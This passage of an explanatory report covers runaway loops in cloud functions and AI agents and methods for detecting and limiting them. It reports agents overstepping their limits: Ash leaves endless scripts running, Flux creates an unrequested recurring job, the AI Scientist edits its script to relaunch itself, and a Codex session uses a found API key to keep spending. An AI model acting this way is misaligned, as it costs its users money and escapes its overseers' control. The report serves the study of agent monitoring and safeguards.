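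The setting has only two values, `Allow` and `Terminate`, so a customer who needs 40 invocations can't raise the limit to 50. They have to turn detection off for that function, which also stops Lambda from recording the metric for it. To be safe, they need to add their own limit, such as a maximum page number. Alternatively, they could keep detection on and do more work in each invocation. If each of the customer's two functions fetched ten pages at a time, they could collect about 320 pages before reaching the limit.

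### Hop limits and GitHub's token rule

Internet routers have long used a simpler count. Data crosses the internet in packets, which pass from router to router. When a connection fails, routers can temporarily have inconsistent routes and send a packet in circles. The 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol therefore gives every packet a "time to live", a number from 0 to 255 that the sender chooses. Each router must lower the number by at least 1 and discard the packet if it reaches zero. The specification defined the number in seconds, but in practice it limits how many routers a packet can pass through, and IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, calls it the hop limit.

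A packet's hop limit counts every step, including those through routers it hasn't visited before, whereas Lambda counts returns to the same function. A long route with no loop can therefore exhaust a hop limit. This rarely causes trouble, because a common starting value is 64 and most routes are much shorter. A limit like this is harder to choose for functions, because a legitimate chain may need three steps or 3,000.

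The hop limit also has much better coverage than Lambda's loop detection. Every router must lower the number, whereas an event can pass through DynamoDB, which Lambda's detection doesn't support. The sender doesn't need a recent library, and no setting lets a packet circulate forever.

GitHub Actions tries to prevent loops without counting runs. The service runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a code repository. A workflow might format newly uploaded code and then upload the result, which could start the workflow again. GitHub gives each workflow a temporary credential, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for making changes to the repository. Its documentation says that most events created with this token don't start a new workflow, to prevent accidental loops. When the workflow uploads the formatted code with this token, the upload succeeds but doesn't start another run.

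GitHub thus stops an accidental loop before its first repetition, whereas Lambda allows about 16. But GitHub also blocks more harmless runs. For example, if another workflow in the repository tests every upload, it won't test the formatted version, although the developer may well want it to.

GitHub's documentation suggests using a different credential when one workflow should start another. This also removes the protection, and a developer who changes the credential to get the tests running may not realize that the formatting workflow can now restart itself. Even with the original token, a workflow can start another by explicit request, through the `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events, so a deliberate loop remains possible.

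### Google Cloud, Azure and Cloudflare

Neither Google Cloud nor Microsoft's Azure seems to have an equivalent to Lambda's detector. Google's guide to functions triggered by Firestore, the database in the Milkie Way case, warns that writing to the document that triggered the function can create an infinite loop. It tells developers to make the function exit when there is nothing to change, but this doesn't help if the developer forgets the check or gets it wrong.

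When a function fails to process a message from an Azure storage queue five times, Azure moves the message to a separate "poison" queue. This does the same job as the dead-letter queue in SQS, and neither catches self-triggering loops, because their invocations don't fail.

Cloudflare comes closer, because it limits how many of its small programs, called Workers, a single request can pass through. This can stop Workers that keep calling each other while the original request is open. But an alarm starts new work after the earlier request has ended. The $34,895 loop was a chain of alarms, and whatever limits Cloudflare had at the time didn't stop it.

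## What runaway loops have been documented in AI agents?

The $34,895 Cloudflare loop ran in an AI agent, but no model's output kept it going. The largest collection of agent overspending reports comes from GitHub issues, the public threads where users report faults. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 110 entries from 21 open-source agent projects, 63 of which Khan counts as confirmed incidents. Many of the entries aren't about loops, and the loops Khan describes in detail happen inside a single run.

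### How Khan built the catalogue

Khan, an independent researcher, selected popular agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 1,000 stars. Each project also had to offer some kind of budget or token limit, or have an issue whose title mentioned overspending. Khan then searched the projects' issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and examined 167 candidates. Khan kept the 110 issues that included a dollar loss or a jump in token use, a specific description of the failure, or an acknowledgement of the problem by the project's maintainers.

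The 63 confirmed incidents are reports from users whose costs overran. In another 28 entries, maintainers acknowledge that their software has no working budget control. Another 14 entries are requests for such a control, and five are borderline.

A second person, who hadn't seen Khan's choices, labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's acknowledgement or a feature request. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. (The sample is slightly larger than the catalogue because it keeps three ratings from before a renumbering.) Two people choosing labels at random would also agree sometimes, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

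kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The raters would agree about 35% of the time by chance, given how often they used each label. With observed agreement of 0.894, kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or 0.837, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is a good result for the labels, but it doesn't directly support the figure of 63, because none of the four labels means "confirmed incident". Eighty-two entries have one of the two bug labels. Khan arrived at the 63 in a separate, coarser sorting that nobody can reproduce by filtering the public file.

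The dates also seem inconsistent. Khan describes two rounds of collection, in the summer and autumn of 2025, which together supplied 109 entries, yet 15 of the 110 date from 2026. This is a reason not to rely on the exact counts, but the issues are public, so their existence isn't in doubt.

### What went wrong in the 110 entries

Khan sorts all 110 entries, including the requests and acknowledgements, into eight mechanisms.

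| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users can't see correctly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

In a retry loop, an agent keeps retrying a failed step with no limit on the total cost. When an agent delegates parts of its task to others, the typical fault is that several agents check a shared budget at the same time, before any of them has recorded its spending, so each one finds enough money left.

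The raters agreed much less about mechanisms (kappa 0.44) than about labels. If both used the eight categories about equally often, they chose the same one for only a little over half of the entries. Many cases fit two categories. For example, when one user tried to switch off retries after a timeout and the software ignored the setting, the case could count as a retry loop or as an ignored setting. The count of 27 retry loops is therefore only approximate.

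The largest reported loss is about $2,150 (€2,000), from a single user of Danswer, an open-source tool for searching a company's documents. It makes up most of the catalogue's total reported losses but is only about 3% of Milkie Way's bill. Khan gives no cause for it, so it can't count as a loop.

A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop. Like Codex, Claude Code shortens, or compacts, a conversation that gets too long. In this case it kept compacting, presumably because the shortened conversation was still too long or soon grew back. The developers released a fix within two days of the report. Another Claude Code entry describes the same symptom, and its thread refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025, so either the fix was incomplete or the loop had more than one cause.

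An entry about Mastra, a framework for building agents, shows that even a single call can be expensive. Mastra's observer, which uses a model to keep track of the agent's work, sent up to 2 million tokens in one call. At $20 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $40, and a limit on the number of calls wouldn't have prevented it.

### Why the catalogue gives no failure rate

Khan searched specifically for cases of overspending and included some projects because someone had complained about it. The catalogue therefore shows only that the problem recurs in software by many different developers, which is all Khan claims. It can't give a failure rate, because GitHub doesn't record how many agents ran without trouble. It also omits closed products such as Cursor.

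To check whether the keywords had created the pattern, Khan looked at 20 other projects, chosen by popularity alone. Out of 3,461 issues, Khan read 186 in full and found 63 that seemed to qualify, spread over 12 of the projects. (The match with the earlier figure of 63 is a coincidence.) This makes it less likely that the main mechanisms are an artefact of the original search. But only one person classified the issues, and most of the 63 classifications are based on a title and first comment. Even a reliable estimate of the share of issues that qualify wouldn't show what share of agents overspend, because projects with more users collect more complaints.

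Entries per year rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025. Khan doesn't treat this as a sign that agents are getting worse, because the number of agent projects grew over the same period.

Khan also writes that no overrun in the catalogue was prevented before a user had paid for it. The method makes this result almost inevitable, because a user whose budget limit works has no reason to open an issue. The result is therefore weak evidence that existing safeguards fail.

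### Two agents that kept answering each other

The best evidence of a loop across runs comes from an experiment in early 2026, reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents. The agents had their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to the chat service Discord. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat channels, tools, stored memory and a scheduler.

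OpenClaw can start an agent without a message from anyone. A heartbeat starts the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist. A cron job starts it at a chosen time, either once or repeatedly. The agents could edit the checklist and create cron jobs, so they could give themselves follow-up tasks.

The researchers began studying loops after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop, with each request coming from someone other than the agents' owner.

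In the first attempt, the user asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped.

The second request would create an endless loop, because each check would change the file Ash was checking. Ash wrote two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

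The third attempt came close to reproducing the thumbnail loop. The user asked Ash to contact another agent, Flux, on Discord. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began responding to them, so its output became its input. It posted its own source code to compare itself with the supposed second Flux. After about six minutes, Flux recognized the mistake and ended the conversation.

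The fourth attempt produced a loop that lasted at least nine days. The user told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so every message called for a reply, and the instructions included no stopping condition. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which the user hadn't requested, and Flux created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

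Each reply ended one agent's run and started the other's, so the conversation was a chain with a fan-out of 1, like two Lambda functions that trigger each other through two queues. The cron job was more like the timer in Schram's case, except that an agent created it.

### Nine days for about a dollar

The conversation used about 60,000 tokens. Even at a fairly high price of $20 per million tokens, that comes to

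60,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $20 = $1.20,

or about 13 cents a day. The single Mastra call used 33 times as many tokens as the nine-day conversation.

The real bill may have been higher, because 60,000 tokens seems too few to include everything the model had to read. OpenClaw adds several files of instructions to every turn, and an agent usually needs the earlier conversation as well. If the 60,000 tokens were 120 messages of 500 tokens each, and the model reread the whole conversation every time, it would have processed 500 + 1,000 + ... + 60,000 tokens, or about 3.6 million. At the same price, that would cost $73, or less with caching. That is about a thousandth of Milkie Way's bill, even though this loop lasted much longer than Milkie Way's two hours.

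The conversation was cheap because two agents chatting on Discord produce little text per hour. Flux's cron job could easily have cost more. If it started a run every five minutes and each run used 10,000 tokens (both invented figures), it would use 2.88 million tokens a day, which would cost $57.60 at the same price. But the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to start, at least until an OpenClaw update partway through the study, so the actual cost may have been far lower.

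Ash's two scripts may have used no tokens, since a script can check a file without calling a model. They still used the owner's computing resources, and a spending cap on model calls wouldn't have stopped them.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures were possible and didn't estimate their frequency. They deliberately caused the nine-day loop with an instruction that practically required it. The two scripts are stronger evidence of a fault in the agent, because the user asked for monitoring and Ash chose to make it permanent.

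### The AI Scientist's script

An earlier case involved the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in August 2024. The system uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. Sakana reported that in one run the system edited its experiment script so that the script launched itself again. The number of running processes kept growing until a person intervened.

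This can happen even if each copy launches only one more. If every copy waits for the next to finish, none ever finishes, and the machine fills up with waiting copies.

Unlike the loop on Cloudflare, this one came from a line of code that a model wrote. But the line restarted the experiment script, not the agent. The copies probably didn't need any further decisions from a model, so the loop would have used computing time and memory rather than tokens. Like the developer who saves thumbnails in the wrong bucket, the AI Scientist wrote code that triggered itself.

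### First-hand reports from 2026

People who run agents on timers have also described large unexpected expenses, mostly in blog posts. Few of these accounts are detailed enough to check, and they usually give token or call counts rather than dollar amounts.

*How a Silent Cron Loop Burned Through My Entire AI Token Budget* (Mojabi, 2026) describes several OpenClaw agents with cron jobs for tasks such as morning briefings and journal writing. Each job was supposed to run in its own session, but an outdated setting pointed several of them to the main session. The token budget ran out in 20 minutes, perhaps partly because each job had to process the main conversation as well as its own task.

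Shifu's *The Autonomous Agent Trap* reports an OpenClaw health check that ran every 55 minutes and led to more than 300 model calls a day. That is about 26 checks a day, so each must have made 11 or 12 calls. The timer worked properly, but the agent did too much on each run, which a count of runs wouldn't reveal.

*Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* describes a heartbeat that got out of control between 02:47 and 05:24. The agent checked its session status and archived material, which used more tokens and led to another status check. At the default interval, a heartbeat would start only five or six times in that period, so most of the repetition probably happened inside the runs. The author recommends explicitly telling the agent to do nothing when no work is needed, and checking its instructions for phrases like "find your own work". Such phrases may lead an agent to start new work during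 a routine check.

*Cron Isn't Sexy But It's Load-Bearing* describes a retry loop in a system where several cron jobs overlapped. One job hit a rate limit, the provider's maximum number of requests in a given period, and kept retrying immediately, which kept it over the limit. The author found that the system had used 466,000 tokens on a day of almost no activity, which would cost $9.32 at $20 per million tokens.

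Timers started the jobs in all four cases, so these cases resemble Schram's batch program on Cloudflare more than the thumbnail function. None of them establishes that an agent created any of the timers.

A report on OpenAI's community forum describes a case closer to an agent creating more work for itself. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex session used up its subscription quota in July 2026 and wrote a program to call OpenAI's models through the pay-as-you-go service, which cost $453 in one day. The user had been running the agent in a folder that also held an application's settings file containing the key for the paid service. The user accepts part of the blame for trusting Codex based on experience with a different product.

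At $20 per million tokens, $453 would buy more than 22 million tokens, nearly 400 times as many as Ash and Flux used in nine days. The subscription limit capped spending only on the subscription. This is one user's account, not a finding by OpenAI. It also doesn't amount to a chain by itself, because one program that keeps calling a model can spend a lot without starting another program like itself.

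### Inside one run or across several

The retry loops and the compaction loop in Khan's catalogue stayed inside one run, although Khan doesn't sort the loops this way. Delegation is less clear, because each agent that receives part of a task may start its own run. But those runs normally serve the first agent's task, and they form a long chain only if the new agents keep delegating.

The table sorts the individual cases by what caused the next repetition.

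| Case | Where the repetition happened | What caused the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code compaction | Inside a run | The agent's handling of a long conversation |
| Overnight heartbeat | Probably inside runs | The agent's own status checks |
| Health check every 55 minutes | Across runs, with many calls inside each | A timer |
| Jobs in the wrong session | Across runs | Timers |
| Rate-limit retries | Inside scheduled jobs | Retry code |
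| Ash's two scripts | Outside the agent | Endless loops in code that Ash wrote |
| AI Scientist | Outside the agent | A script that launched itself |
| Ash and Flux's conversation | Across runs | Each agent's message to the other |
| Flux's message check | Across runs | A timer that Flux created |
| Codex program | Unclear | A program that Codex wrote |

The conversation between Ash and Flux is the only clear case in which each agent's run started the next, and a person had told them to do it. Flux's message check is the only clear example of an agent setting up its own recurring runs. No agent in these cases created jobs that created more jobs until the number grew out of control.

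Agents may have had little tendency to schedule their own work. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal and usually asked a person for instructions instead, even after being told to act autonomously. The faulty scheduler may have contributed, but the researchers didn't see agents take this kind of initiative after the update either. The agents used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

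Some of these loops have probably gone unnoticed because they cost too little to attract attention, like the $40-a-month alarm loop on Cloudflare.

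## Can loop detection recognise a loop made by an agent?

Lambda's loop detection depends on three conditions. Every service in the loop has to pass the invocation count along, the same function has to start each time, and a function that keeps restarting has to be a likely mistake. None of these conditions holds reliably for an agent that creates its own follow-up jobs. Other detectors check an agent's code for missing limits, or check a running agent for signs that it has stopped making progress. Researchers have measured how well some of these detectors work, but mostly on loops inside a single run.

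### A build check that schedules itself

At 9:00 a developer asks an agent to publish a new version of an application once its build has finished. (A build turns source code into a program that people can run, which can take hours for a large project.) The agent finds the build unfinished, schedules another check in ten minutes and stops. At 9:10 a new run does the same.

A scheduler could give these runs a lineage record by stamping each job with the original task, the run that created the job (its parent) and a count. When the agent requests a follow-up job, the scheduler copies the task from the current run's stamp, enters the current run as the parent and adds 1 to the count. The model never writes the stamp, so it can't leave it out or get it wrong.

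Recording the task and the parent on each stamp matters when runs create more than one job. If every run creates three jobs, the count in the third generation is only 3, but the task has already led to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 follow-up jobs. Because every stamp includes the task, the scheduler can count them all. This scheduler is a sketch of a possible design, not an existing product.

### Where the record gets lost

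The stamp survives only if every follow-up job goes through the scheduler, and agents have many other ways to leave work for later.

Suppose the agent writes "check the build again" in a to-do file. A heartbeat, like the one in OpenClaw, later starts a run that reads the file, checks the build and leaves the note in place. Because a timer started this run, the scheduler treats it as a new task with a count of 0. The software could stamp each file with the count of the run that wrote it, but a run may read 20 files, and it's often unclear which of them led to its next action. If the software used the highest count, as Lambda does for a batch of messages, one long chain would raise the count of every run that read a note from it.

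An email can also start a run. The mail software could put the stamp in the email's header. A reply usually identifies the message it answers, so the software could often match the reply to the stamped email. It couldn't do this if the other person wrote a new email instead of replying, or if a program along the way copied only the text.

A message to another agent is harder to trace, because the other agent may belong to someone else and use a different scheduler. Both schedulers would have to read the same stamp and pass it on. Ash and Flux exchanged messages through Discord for nine days, and a counter on only one side would have treated each message as a new request.

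An agent that can run commands can also set the computer's own timer, which will later start the agent without a stamp. The scheduler could refuse to start unstamped runs, but that would block timers people set on purpose. It's probably better to take away the agent's permission to set outside timers, so it has to use the scheduler.

### The same agent, but not the same job

A Lambda function usually does one thing, so 16 invocations of it in one chain are suspicious. But a single agent may handle builds, email and reports. If it checks a build, runs the tests, writes the release notes and emails the team in four separate runs, the same program has started four times without repeating any work.

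The scheduler would therefore have to compare the jobs rather than the program that carries them out. This is hard because a model writes new instructions for each job. "Check whether build 812 has finished" and "See if 812 is done yet" are the same job in different words, while "Continue with the next step" could describe different work every time. Counting all the runs that belong to one task avoids the comparison, but it also treats a long, varied project like a loop.

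### Why waiting looks like a loop

Even a complete record doesn't show whether the agent should carry on. The table shows two builds. One takes three hours, and the other crashes at 9:05 without reporting the crash, so its status stays at "running".

| Run | Start | Parent | Count | Three-hour build | Crashed build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | none | 0 | Unfinished, schedules a check | Unfinished, schedules a check |
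| B | 9:10 | A | 1 | Unfinished, schedules a check | Unfinished, schedules a check |
| C | 9:20 | B | 2 | Unfinished, schedules a check | Unfinished, schedules a check |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| S | 12:00 | R | 18 | Finished, publishes the new version | Unfinished, schedules a check |

The two chains have identical stamps at every step. A limit of 16, like Lambda's, would stop both before noon, and the developer with the healthy build would return to find the new version unpublished. With no limit, the agent watching the crashed build would run 144 times a day.

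Lambda's loop detection has the same weakness, as one customer discovered when their functions fetched pages of data. That design was unusual for a Lambda function, but checking again later is one of the main reasons to let an agent schedule its own work. Counting the agent's runs can't distinguish the two builds, because the information that separates them is on the build server.

### Looking for missing limits in the code

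Another approach is to find possible loops before the agent runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that does this by static analysis, reading the code without executing it. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tools, agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping limit. In a feedback path, the result of one step leads back to an earlier step.

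The analyser translates each project into a graph, because searching the code for ordinary loops would miss many of these paths. In LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, a developer can list the steps and the connections between them, and the framework handles the repetition. The graph's nodes include the places that control repetition, the costly calls to models or tools, and the places where stored data grows. Its edges show which step can lead to which, including connections that the framework makes implicitly.

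The analyser then looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, since only such a group can contain a circular path. It keeps the groups that the agent can enter and that involve agent actions, costly calls or growing data. For each group, it identifies what determines whether the path repeats and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

### A web search without an end

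One of the loops that Hou and colleagues found is in bisheng, an open-source project. Its code for calling models from the company Moonshot works like this:

1. The code sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
3. The code sends the longer conversation back to the model.
4. The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools.

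The graph has three nodes, for the loop, the model call and the growing conversation, and an edge leading back to the start. The loop has an exit, but the analyser doesn't count it as a limit because it depends on the model's reply. The code sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit.

The code also contains a `break`, but it exits only the inner loop that goes through the tools the model has requested, so it doesn't prevent a runaway outer loop. As printed, the `break` runs when the model requests any tool other than web search, and the outer loop then sends the unchanged conversation again. If the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, the outer loop would never end.

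In practice, most models would stop searching after a while and answer. Hou and colleagues confirmed their findings by reading the code, so a "confirmed" failure is a code path without a reliable limit. It doesn't mean anyone saw the agent run forever or got a bill for it.

### A limit on the inner agent

Many agents have a turn limit, but it may cover only part of the loop. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most 20 turns, and a second agent evaluates it and can send it back. If nothing limits the rejections, the first agent could use 1,000 turns over 50 attempts without exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues count such a loop as uncovered, because the turn limit applies to the inner agent and the repetition happens outside it.

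The build check has the same structure, because a limit on a single run doesn't cover the scheduler that connects the runs. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce limits at the level where the feedback arises. For follow-up jobs, that would be the scheduler.

### What the analyser found

Hou and colleagues ran the analyser on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. It picked out 340 possible loops in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded the ones that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, so the precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 91.9%.

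The most common pattern was unlimited retries (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and agents exchanging messages without a turn limit (14). All six false alarms involved a real feedback path with a limit that the analyser did not detect, such as a maximum of two tool calls.

The number of loops the analyser missed is harder to establish. Hou and colleagues also had Codex and a plain language model search the same 264 projects, and these found seven loops that the analyser hadn't reported, so it missed at least seven and found 68. But all three methods could have missed the same loop, and the comparison didn't cover the roughly 6,300 projects where the analyser had found no candidates. The researchers also don't describe a manual review of the 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded. Some of those may have been real loops, because the model kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed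 loops when the researchers ran the filtering twice more on the same candidates.

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the total, which is best read as a minimum for the kinds of loop the analyser can recognise. The analyser works on eight frameworks, and Hou and colleagues say its support for project-specific schedulers is limited. They also exclude agents that repeat themselves without progress in ways the code doesn't show.

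Both of these restrictions apply to the build check. The agent's code may contain no loop, only a tool for scheduling a job, and the chain exists because the model keeps calling that tool. If the analyser accounted for the scheduler, it could draw an edge from the tool back to the start of the agent and report that no limit covers it. That warning would be useful before release, but it would apply to every agent with the same tool, including those that always stop in time, and it wouldn't identify which running chain is stuck.

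### Repeated actions

A detector has to watch a running agent to find a stuck chain. The simplest detectors look for identical actions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that computes a short code from each tool call and its arguments, and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. It first warns the agent, then asks the user whether to continue. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the detector triggers after five identical calls in a row, so that an agent reading a long file page by page doesn't set it off.

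These rules check only the call, but its result matters too. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a repeated call as a loop only if it returns exactly the same result as before. Its tests used CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves through many small tool calls. About 30% of the repeated calls made by the main model, Qwen3-8B, returned something new. A detector that ignored results would have counted these as loops.

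Even exact repeats often do no lasting harm. Across six models, an average of 59.5% of the runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of the runs without one. So about four in ten looping runs still succeeded, and a detector that stopped an agent at its first exact repeat would have ended all of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than half of the looping runs succeeded. (The loops may not have caused all of the extra failures, since harder tasks probably produce more of both.)

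Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, found the same problem with real software projects. They recorded Claude Code on 60 programming tasks and looked for runs that produced the same error message more than once. Nine of the 10 failed runs had a repeated error, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. If a detector had stopped every run at its first repeated error, 80% of the runs it stopped would otherwise have succeeded.

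In the build check, each run checks the status of the same build and gets the same answer, so a rule based on identical calls and results would flag a normal wait as a loop after a few checks. But if the answer includes the elapsed time, it changes every time, and the rule would never detect the loop when the build has crashed.

These detectors also keep their history within a single run. Each build check is a new run with an empty history, so the checks would never reach a limit of five identical calls. To count calls across runs, the scheduler would have to store the calls and their results under the original task, which again requires a lineage record.

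The empty history may also make the agent more likely to repeat itself. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in the middle of CodeGym tasks and compared Qwen3-8B's next action with and without the record of its most recent call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Qwen3-8B is small and stronger models may do better, but it seems sensible to tell each follow-up run what the previous runs did and found.

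Blocking repeated calls isn't a good substitute for stopping the chain. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. In the build check, a blocker like this that worked across runs would keep returning "unfinished" from the first check even after the build had finished, turning a healthy wait into an endless loop.

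### Near-identical outputs

An agent can also loop without repeating itself exactly. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried to detect this by converting each of an agent's outputs into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists were. Their test data were 1,575 recorded runs of an agent application that answers questions about the stock market. They labelled the runs partly by hand and found 57 with a "bad cycle", in which the agent hit its step limit or kept producing information it already had.

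The table shows the best reported result for each method. The numbers for the last method and the false alarms for repeated sequences are calculated from the published rates, so they are approximate.

| What the method looks for | Bad cycles found (of 57) | False alarms (of 1,518 other runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that occur unusually often | 25 | 525 |
| Repeated sequences of calls | 50 | 114 |
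| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 49 | 30 |

Checking only for similar outputs caused many false alarms, because the daily prices of two companies look alike as text even when the numbers are quite different. The method flagged an agent as looping when it was making progress comparing two shares. The build check could cause the same kind of false alarm, since "41% complete" and "42% complete" are almost identical as text.

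The combined method is the most promising, with 30 false alarms and eight misses. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 62%, but this depends heavily on how common loops are. About one run in 28 in this data had a bad cycle. If only one in 1,000 did and the method worked equally well, 100,000 runs would produce about 86 correct alarms and nearly 2,000 false ones, lowering precision to about 4%. Real performance may also be lower because George and colleagues report results for the settings that worked best on the same runs they tested. They analysed completed runs and left real-time detection for future work.

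Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried a version of the combined method on customer-service agents. It scored a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one 67% of the time, while counting the steps alone did so about 72% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Most of the failures came from agents giving up too early, so this wasn't a fair test of loop detection. But it does suggest that a complicated detector should have to beat a simple step count before anyone relies on it.

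### Unchanged surroundings

Some detectors check whether the agent has changed anything and ignore what it writes. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes one that looks for several patterns, including an agent that keeps rereading the same material without making an edit. It uses fixed rules instead of a model, so the check uses no tokens.

*TIDE* (2026) defines a loop more strictly. An agent completes a cycle when it returns to an earlier state, which may be harmless if it then tries something new. It is in a loop only if it immediately repeats the same cycle. The paper's loop ratio is the share of the agent's actions that belong to these repeated cycles.

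This test would flag an agent that is waiting for a build even if all is well, because the agent isn't supposed to change anything while it waits. An agent could also easily defeat the test by accident. If it adds "10:20, still unfinished" to a log on every check, the log keeps changing and the chain appears to make progress. Ash's two scripts kept a file changing in the same way.

### A second model as judge

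Since fixed rules confuse waiting, retrying and looping, some systems use another model to detect loops. Li and colleagues use rules that need little computation to choose when to call that model. Their controller watches a coding agent for repeated errors, a high density of errors, and runs more than 1.25 times the 90th-percentile length of earlier successful runs. If one appears, the model reads a summary of the agent's recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck.

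If the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the controller first prompts the agent to try a different approach. It ends the run only if the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck. Extremely long runs with several signs of trouble at once trigger a forced stop that the judge can't overrule.

On 277 programming tasks, this guard on its own reduced costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet but fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. Three repetitions of each test are too few to be sure of either change. The figures don't show how often the judge mistook a difficult task for a loop.

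*Wink* (2026) describes a model-based detector in everyday use. The detector checked coding agents at fixed intervals and flagged loops in 2,232 of about 42,800 runs, or 5.21%. This is the largest count available, but it includes any false alarms and leaves out any loops the detector missed, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents loop.

Tests on related failures are a reason for caution. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether model judges could spot agents that claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't. On a set of customer-service tasks, no combination of five judges and five prompt styles scored above 65% on the measure Naagarajan and Streif used. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, a judge labelled 99% of runs as failures. They explain that success depended on the final contents of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite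 message as a failed one.

The judge would have the same difficulty with the build check. If its summary contains only 15 checks, each answered "unfinished", it can't tell a slow build from a crashed one. It would need more evidence, such as a build server log whose last line is from 9:05.

A judge does have one advantage with scheduled jobs, which is the time between runs. Within a run, some systems let the agent continue while the judge is working, and *Cadence* (2026) warns that a serious fault can escalate before the judge finishes. With ten minutes between build checks, the judge has plenty of time to finish before the next run starts.

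### Testing for progress between runs

None of the false-alarm and miss rates above come from agents that scheduled their own follow-up jobs, and there seem to be no published rates for such agents. The closest results, from George and colleagues, cover single runs of one application.

A scheduler could avoid some guesswork by requiring the agent to name, for each job it creates, something that should change before the job runs. For the build, this could be the time of the latest line in the server's log. If that time hasn't changed for three checks in a row, the scheduler could pause the chain and notify the developer. The scheduler would compare the times itself, so it wouldn't rely on the model's own report of its progress.

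Li and colleagues' method of learning from earlier successes could also work here. If 90% of previous builds finished within two hours, the scheduler could trigger a closer inspection after two and a half hours. The three-hour build would then get an unnecessary inspection, which would waste much less than an unnecessary stop.

Neither method helps much when the agent is waiting for a person to answer an email. Nothing changes until the answer arrives, and there may be no typical waiting time, so it is hard to distinguish a colleague who will reply tomorrow from one who has left the company.

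## Would a depth counter stop an agent that keeps creating jobs?

A depth counter counts the steps in a chain of jobs and stops the chain at a fixed number, whether the agent is waiting, working or stuck. It would therefore end repeated checks on a crashed build even if every check looked reasonable. But it works only if each follow-up job inherits the count, and most limits in current agent software reset with every run. Even an inherited count does little to limit an agent that creates several jobs at a time, because the number of jobs can multiply at each step.

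### What the limits in agent frameworks count

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, stops an agent that reaches its recursion limit. The limit covers one execution of the agent's graph, and the developer can change it when starting that execution, as LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains. The tutorial site Machine Learning Plus gives the default as 25 steps, which may be out of date.

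LangGraph's recursion limit counts steps rather than individual model or tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Another user found from the source code that when a model requests several tools at once, LangGraph runs them all in a single step, so this run used only about 34 steps.

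Scheduling a follow-up job is usually a tool call too. A model could request 20 new jobs in one reply, and together they would count as one step toward the recursion limit.

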